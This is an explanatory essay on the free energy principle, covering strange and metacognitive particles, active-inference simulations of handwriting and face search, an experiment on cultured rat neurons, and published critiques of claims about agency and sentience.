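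The noiseless case poses a difficulty, because once a conservative particle's starting state is known, its sensory path determines its active path. The belief about action is then certain, for ordinary conservative particles as well as strange ones. The fish can be uncertain about what it is doing only if the belief leaves out some of this information, such as the starting state or future sensations. In simulations, the modeller's generative model introduces the uncertainty.

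Whether an animal counts as strange also depends on where the modeller draws the boundary. Many nervous systems send copies of motor commands back to sensory areas. If the neurons that issue the commands count as active states, then active states directly influence internal ones through these copies, and the animal is ordinary. If only the muscles count as active, the same animal may be strange.

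### The thermostat

A household thermostat is a useful test of how much can be concluded from the fact that active states don't directly influence internal states. The room is the external state, the temperature sensor is the sensory state, the control circuit is the internal state and the boiler is the active state. The circuit switches the boiler on, the boiler warms the room, and this warming affects the circuit only through the sensor. Noise is negligible at this scale, and the influences among these states are exactly those of a strange particle.

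If we add a wire that reports to the circuit whether the boiler is running, the thermostat becomes an ordinary particle. It heats the house as before and has, if anything, better information about what it is doing. It also remains an agent as Sandved-Smith and Da Costa define one, because its active paths still depend on its internal ones. The missing influence of active paths on internal ones therefore affects what a particle has to infer, but not whether it is an agent in their sense.

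One way to exclude the thermostat is to require its state to encode a different belief for each temperature that its sensor readings imply. A circuit with only two settings, on and off, fails this test if readings of 15 and 17 degrees both leave it on. A digital controller that stores the reading passes, however. The review suggests a more demanding criterion, the temporal depth of the generative model, meaning how far ahead it covers the consequences of action. A simple thermostat's model has almost none. Temporal depth seems closer to what people mean by an agent than whether a wire is present, but it is a matter of degree, and the typology doesn't include it.

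The companion paper also discusses the thermostat, along with panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. Panpsychism is a natural worry here because even an inert particle counts as inferring its surroundings. The paper cautiously asks how far different particles can have "an elementary form of inference or sentience", and concludes that strange kinds "may be apt for describing sentient behaviour". Sentience in this weak sense means responding to sensations as if inferring their causes, which does not imply that the particle feels anything. On this reading, the theory describes things throughout nature in terms of inference without attributing minds to them. The typology alone cannot justify a stronger reading, because a thermostat meets its conditions.

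### Beliefs about beliefs

The companion paper suggests that the fish would need beliefs about its own beliefs to recognise itself as an agent. Da Costa and Sandved-Smith (2024) worked out a first version of this idea in a short commentary, *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles*. They split the internal states of a strange particle into a higher and a lower set. The higher set may influence the lower directly, but the lower can influence the higher only through the blanket. The higher states then encode a belief about the lower states, which encode part of the particle's belief about the world. They call such a particle metacognitive. Their example is a person who suddenly can't taste coffee, is surprised, and acts on the surprise.

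Their longer paper calls this arrangement passive metacognition and adds an active form, in which one particle sits inside another. The inner particle has its own sensory and active states, and its outside world is the outer particle's internal states. Its actions are "mental actions", which alter the outer particle's beliefs. Paying attention, for example, could be the act of raising a belief's precision. The paper also corrects earlier work's assumption that every particle has beliefs by definition. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa require a particle to have only a blanket, and call it cognitive if its internal paths also encode beliefs about the outside.

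They use the nested arrangement to explain why the fish has no sense of agency. Its beliefs cover external events and its own actions, but not its own internal states, so it cannot represent any link between those states and what it does. An inner particle has beliefs about the internal states and can represent the link. They measure the strength of the sense of agency by the mutual information, under the inner particle's beliefs, between the lower internal path and the active path:

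$$D\left[Q(\mu^{(1)},a^{(1)})\,\|\,Q(\mu^{(1)})\,Q(a^{(1)})\right]$$

The superscript marks the outer, lower level. The measure is zero if the inner particle treats thought and action as unrelated.

By this measure, though, a particle that knew the state of its lower level perfectly would, oddly, have no sense of agency. Suppose that the lower level is in one of two equally likely states, one encoding certainty of a move to the left and the other certainty of a move to the right. The measure is then $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. If the inner particle finds out which state the lower level is in, nothing is left to vary and the measure falls to zero. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it can't distinguish thoughts causing movements from movements causing thoughts. The measure would have to take causal direction into account.

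The nesting could in principle go on forever, but Sandved-Smith and Da Costa argue that it stops because each further layer makes the particle's beliefs more complex and must improve its predictions enough to justify that complexity. They conjecture that there is always an innermost "cognitive core" that encodes beliefs but is never the object of a belief.

They leave the exact conditions for such particles, and simulations of them, to future work. They do make one testable prediction, that the measure above should correlate with how people behave in the squares task as they work out which of several squares on a screen they are steering with a control. They also expect some populations of neurons to originate the chemical signals that adjust activity elsewhere in the brain, as the higher level would have to do.

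Da Costa and Sandved-Smith have since turned from agency to experience. *A Mathematical Perspective on Neurophenomenology* (Da Costa, Sandved-Smith and colleagues, 2024), written with Friston, Ramstead and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, applies mathematics to the project of relating people's first-person accounts of experience to measurements of their brains. The paper on metacognitive particles had already proposed that a particle without beliefs about its own interior might have experience with no sense of being separate from the world, a state that some contemplative traditions aim for. That proposal assumes that experience corresponds to the beliefs that internal states encode, which the paper acknowledges is still debated.

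## Simulations, experiments and the debate over a physics of agency

The derivations and the typology involve no measurements of living things. Friston and colleagues illustrate them with two computer simulations from earlier work on active inference, one of handwriting and one of eyes searching a face. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* reuses both as examples of strange particles, but the review had used the handwriting simulation to illustrate precise particles in general. That simulation therefore doesn't show that the distinctive feature of strange particles, that their actions don't influence their internal states, changes what a particle does.

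### Handwriting

The simulated agent has a jointed arm that obeys Newton's laws. Its generative model describes something quite different, a set of fixed points in space that take turns attracting the finger. At time $t$ the model has the finger heading for

$$\ell(t) = \sum_i w_i(t)\,\ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the position of one point and $w_i$ is its current weight. The weights follow the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey, and they peak one after another. The simulated world itself contains no attracting points.

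The arm moves the way the fish in the companion paper swims. The active states apply forces at the joints until what the agent sees and feels matches the model's predictions. Friston and colleagues plot the finger's path in a moving frame of reference, where it looks like a series of the letters j and a.

They then let the agent see the movement but not feel it in its joints, as if it were watching someone else write. One internal state crosses a threshold during down-strokes but not up-strokes, both when the agent writes and when it watches. They compare this response to that of mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it.

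The modeller chose the points and the sequence that give the letters their shapes, but not the forces at the joints. A false belief about invisible attractors is enough to control an arm, which is a real achievement of the method. The mirror response is more interesting for neuroscience, but it arises because the agent uses the same internal states to predict what it feels and what it sees, and other models with that feature could produce it too. Recordings from real mirror neurons could test this explanation, but they would test only this generative model.

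The derivation also starts from the motion and defines the belief as the posterior, whereas the simulation starts from a generative model that the modeller writes down and computes the motion from it. The simulated agent's belief only approximates the posterior, so the agent performs variational inference in the ordinary sense that a computer program does. But it minimises free energy because its programmer built it to, so the simulation is no evidence that a human hand minimises free energy.

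### Searching a face

In the other simulation, the agent sees one small patch of a picture at a time and has three hypotheses about what it shows: an upright, inverted or rotated face. After each look, the agent updates its beliefs and moves its gaze to the place with the lowest expected free energy. Over eight eye movements, it becomes confident, correctly, that the face is upright. It also tends not to return to places it has just inspected, a pattern known in human vision as inhibition of return.

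The companion paper suppresses the agent's preferences in this example, so the agent looks around only to gain information. Suppose the three hypotheses are equally likely and a look shows exactly what is at one spot. If all three images have plain skin there, the agent learns nothing. If the upright face has an eye there and the other two have skin, the expected information gain is 0.64 nats. If all three differ, it is $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats. A second look at the same spot would reveal nothing new, so the agent moves on.

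As Friston and colleagues point out, expected information gain is the same quantity that statisticians use in optimal Bayesian design, the theory of choosing informative experiments. A programmer could therefore have built an agent that searches a face in much the same way without knowing about the free energy principle. The modeller also supplied the agent's three hypotheses about which way up the face was, one of them correct, and the agent would have to choose among them even if the image did not show a face.

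### Neurons in a dish

A laboratory test of the free energy principle requires real cells and predictions that could fail. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, asked whether cultured neurons respond to stimuli as an ideal Bayesian observer would. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, then predicted how such a culture would learn. Friston also co-authored this paper.

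The team grew cortical cells from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes. After about ten days the cells had formed a network that fired spontaneously and responded to electrical pulses. Its task resembled picking out one speaker at a noisy party. Two hidden sources switched on and off randomly and independently, and determined the pulses at 32 electrodes. Half of these electrodes followed source 1 with 75% probability and source 2 with 25% probability, and the other half did the reverse. The neurons received no information about the sources other than the pulses.

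Each session delivered 256 patterns, one per second, followed by about four minutes of rest. The team repeated this session 100 times, for a total of about 14 hours. Neurons at some electrodes began responding mainly to source 1, and those at others mainly to source 2. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which are important for changing the strength of synapses, partly prevented this.

To connect the result with free energy, Isomura and colleagues modelled the culture as a single layer of two units, each adding up its weighted inputs. Earlier mathematical work had shown that the cost function of such a network has the same form as variational free energy under a matching generative model. This gives each part of the network a Bayesian reading:

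| In the network | In the Bayesian reading | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of response | Belief about whether a source is on | The team counted spikes 10 to 30 milliseconds after each pulse |
| Strength of connections | Belief about how the sources produce the pulses | The team estimated it by fitting the model to the responses |
| Firing threshold | Prior probability that a source is on | The team changed the cells' excitability with drugs |

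The team estimated the thresholds and starting connections from only the first ten sessions, then calculated how the network should change over the other ninety. The error in the connection strengths stayed below 4% across 30 control experiments. The team also reports that it predicted more than 80% of the responses in the final session.

Isomura and colleagues used drugs to test whether the firing threshold acts as a prior. In the model, each source is on half the time, and a network that expects each to be on 80% or 20% of the time fails to separate them. The researchers made some cultures more excitable with bicuculline and others less excitable with diazepam. Both treatments suppressed the selective responses, as the model predicted.

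These forecasts could have failed, so they are much better evidence than a simulation. But the 4% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team did not measure the connections directly. It estimated them by fitting the same network model to the later responses, so the figure compares the model's forecast with an estimate from the same model. The forecast of the responses avoids this problem, but its strength as evidence depends on how well simpler forecasts would do. Every session used the same sequence of pulses, so a forecast that the responses stop changing after session 10 would also be partly right.

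Had the predictions failed, they would have refuted the single-layer network or its learning rule rather than the free energy principle. Isomura and colleagues derive the rule from free energy. It combines Hebbian plasticity, in which connections strengthen between cells that are active together, with a process that keeps activity in check. A researcher who adopted this rule for purely biological reasons would make the same predictions. Isomura and colleagues accept that applying the principle requires "a commitment to a particular process theory". They also cite a theorem that any system that minimises a cost function under uncertainty can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference. If so, a Bayesian description of the cells was bound to exist once the network model fitted them.

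The experiment does not bear on agency, because the neurons received pulses in a fixed sequence that nothing they did could change. In the typology's terms, it tested inference and learning but not action.

*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a later review, calls the experiment "the most direct evidence yet" of variational Bayesian inference in cultured networks. That seems right as a comparison with earlier work on cultures.

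Newer research on whole brains also relies on particular models. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* uses one hierarchical generative model to simulate an earlier study, then looks for low-dimensional patterns in the simulated neural activity. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* applies active inference to people's choices.

### Looking for boundaries in data

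In the culture experiment, the researchers decided what was inside and what was outside. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, by Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead, tries to infer such divisions from data. Their algorithm tracks many small moving elements and labels each one, at each moment, as part of an object's interior, its boundary or its surroundings. Because the labels can change over time, the algorithm can follow an object that travels or exchanges matter with its environment, like the burning zone of a fuse. It labelled the parts sensibly in tests on a simulated fuse, a Newton's cradle, the Lorenz attractor (a standard example of chaos) and a simulated cell.

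This partly answers the complaint that modellers draw the boundary wherever it suits them, because here they follow a stated procedure. But the procedure assumes a particular kind of division and searches for the best one. To show that an object really has a blanket, modellers would also have to run the test where there is no object. In Pearson's simulation of chemical spots, empty regions also passed.

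### Model and reality

A Markov blanket can be useful without being a physical boundary. If today's pressure map makes last week's irrelevant to predicting tomorrow's weather, the map is a Markov blanket in the forecaster's model, but it isn't a physical boundary in the atmosphere. The storm also doesn't infer anything when the forecaster uses the model to infer its path. Critics of the free energy principle say that its literature moves without justification from a scientist's inference about a system to inference by the system itself.

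The drug experiment altered the neurons' threshold, which was supposed to encode a prior belief, and learning then failed in the predicted way. This is better evidence that the threshold acts as a prior than a good fit would be. However, many other theories would probably also predict that learning fails when drugs make neurons much too excitable or not excitable enough. A more specific test would be to shift the threshold slightly and predict which mistakes the network makes.

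The descent on free energy is a theorem about systems that meet certain definitions, and the forecast for rat neurons is an empirical claim about one model. Neither establishes the broader claim that organisms survive *by* minimising free energy. Yet the study of human decision-making describes the principle as proposing that systems minimise free energy "to maintain a non-equilibrium steady state". In the review, the steady state is an assumption, and the descent follows from it.

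In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston defends the programme's habit of saying that things behave "as if" they were making inferences. The essay responds to the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, whose book *The Idealized Mind* (2025) concludes that the brain performs probabilistic inference only under idealisation. Friston replies that "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence and need not involve any approximation. In his example, an astronomer can describe the Moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, though landing there requires a finer description that includes the craters. He argues that inference can likewise describe the brain exactly at the scale of large populations of neurons.

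The example is less favourable than it looks, because astronomers who measure the Moon's distance with lasers have to allow for its uneven shape. The sphere is an excellent approximation, but whether it is good enough depends on the precision needed. A more serious difficulty is that the equivalence, as Friston says, "lends itself to multiple interpretations", so the mathematics alone is no reason to prefer inference to a purely physical description of the same neurons. Researchers can justify talking about inference only by what it helps them predict or explain.

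The wording of the companion paper, *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, reflects this caution. In the draft abstract, strange particles "(look as if they) infer" their own actions, and in the published abstract they "can be described as inferring" them. Neither wording implies that the particle makes inferences independently of how someone describes it.

Another objection comes from Kathryn Nave of the University of Edinburgh, who wrote a book on the principle called *A Drive to Survive* and was the guest on Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*. She doubts that stability captures what is distinctive about living things. A boulder is more stable than a mouse, but only the mouse has to keep eating and replacing its own material to remain what it is. The circulating flow in a nonequilibrium steady state captures part of this difference, but it doesn't distinguish living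 things from a candle flame, which has such a flow too.

Pagnoni (2023), in *An exciting path ahead*, thinks the path formulation answers some of these concerns. Researchers in the enactive tradition, which understands mind through the way organisms maintain themselves, had objected that an organism can change drastically during its life and still be the same individual. The path formulation allows for this because it doesn't require a steady state. But its equations still hold the boundary between an organism and the world fixed, and a caterpillar rebuilds that boundary when it becomes a butterfly.

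### The dispute over "sentience"

Pagnoni's article is one of several published commentaries on the companion paper, and the commentators disagree about how much the theory implies about minds. Pagnoni reads the theory as offering a more "deflationary" account of representation, in which an organism's beliefs are simply constraints on how its behaviour unfolds, and no central controller consults them. But Pagnoni also identifies strange particles with sentient beings and says that their models must include a sense of self that extends over time. This doesn't follow from the definition, since the companion paper's fish is a strange particle that doesn't know it is swimming.

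Albarracin goes further, proposing deeply nested strange particles as candidates for consciousness. Albarracin also interprets the typology as an account of resilience, in which inert particles merely resist disturbance, active ones return to their usual states, and strange ones can widen their range of behaviour. These are suggestions about how to use the categories, and Albarracin offers no measurements to support them. Albarracin works at VERSES, a company Da Costa also joined, and thanks Da Costa and Ramstead for discussions that improved the commentary. The commentary ends with social norms that develop over generations. *From particles to collectives* (Eluchans, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2023) also extends the discussion to groups.

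The most critical of these commentaries is *From Physics to Sentience* by Sheikhbahaee and colleagues, one of whom, Casper Hesp, had previously written a paper with Friston and Da Costa. The commentators suggest that linking strange particles to sentience "might be premature". They argue that a system that keeps itself going may be sentient in the limited sense that information is good or bad for its survival, but that this does not make it conscious. They also point out that the companion paper quotes Werner Heisenberg and David Bohm on consciousness without explaining how consciousness relates to its own definition of sentience.

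They also object that the paper uses "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably. They argue that autonomy requires meaningful internal dynamics, while agency requires planning towards goals that the system explicitly represents. A bacterium swimming towards sugar might therefore be autonomous without being an agent. The thermostat supports their point because it meets the conditions for a strange particle but does not plan.

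Sheikhbahaee and colleagues see two opposite risks. Calling particles sentient may suggest panpsychism, which Friston and his co-authors reject. But if even a person's goals exist only "as if", the theory may seem to explain away what matters to conscious beings. A narrower term, such as "inferential behaviour", would avoid much of the first problem. The second depends on whether "as if" is a complete account of a person's goals or applies only at one level of description, and the mathematics doesn't determine which.

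Their technical objection is that the paper relies on "relevant" time intervals without saying how long these are. Generalised coordinates approximate a path only for a limited time. For a rhythm that follows a sine curve, a fifth-order approximation made at the start of a cycle is less than half a percent too high after a quarter of the cycle. After a full cycle it gives 46.5, where the true value is zero. A filter can still track the rhythm because it keeps correcting itself as new sensations arrive. But a single set of derivatives is of little use for predicting what an animal will do several heartbeats later, so planning over longer periods needs a different representation. The face simulation uses one that divides time into discrete steps.
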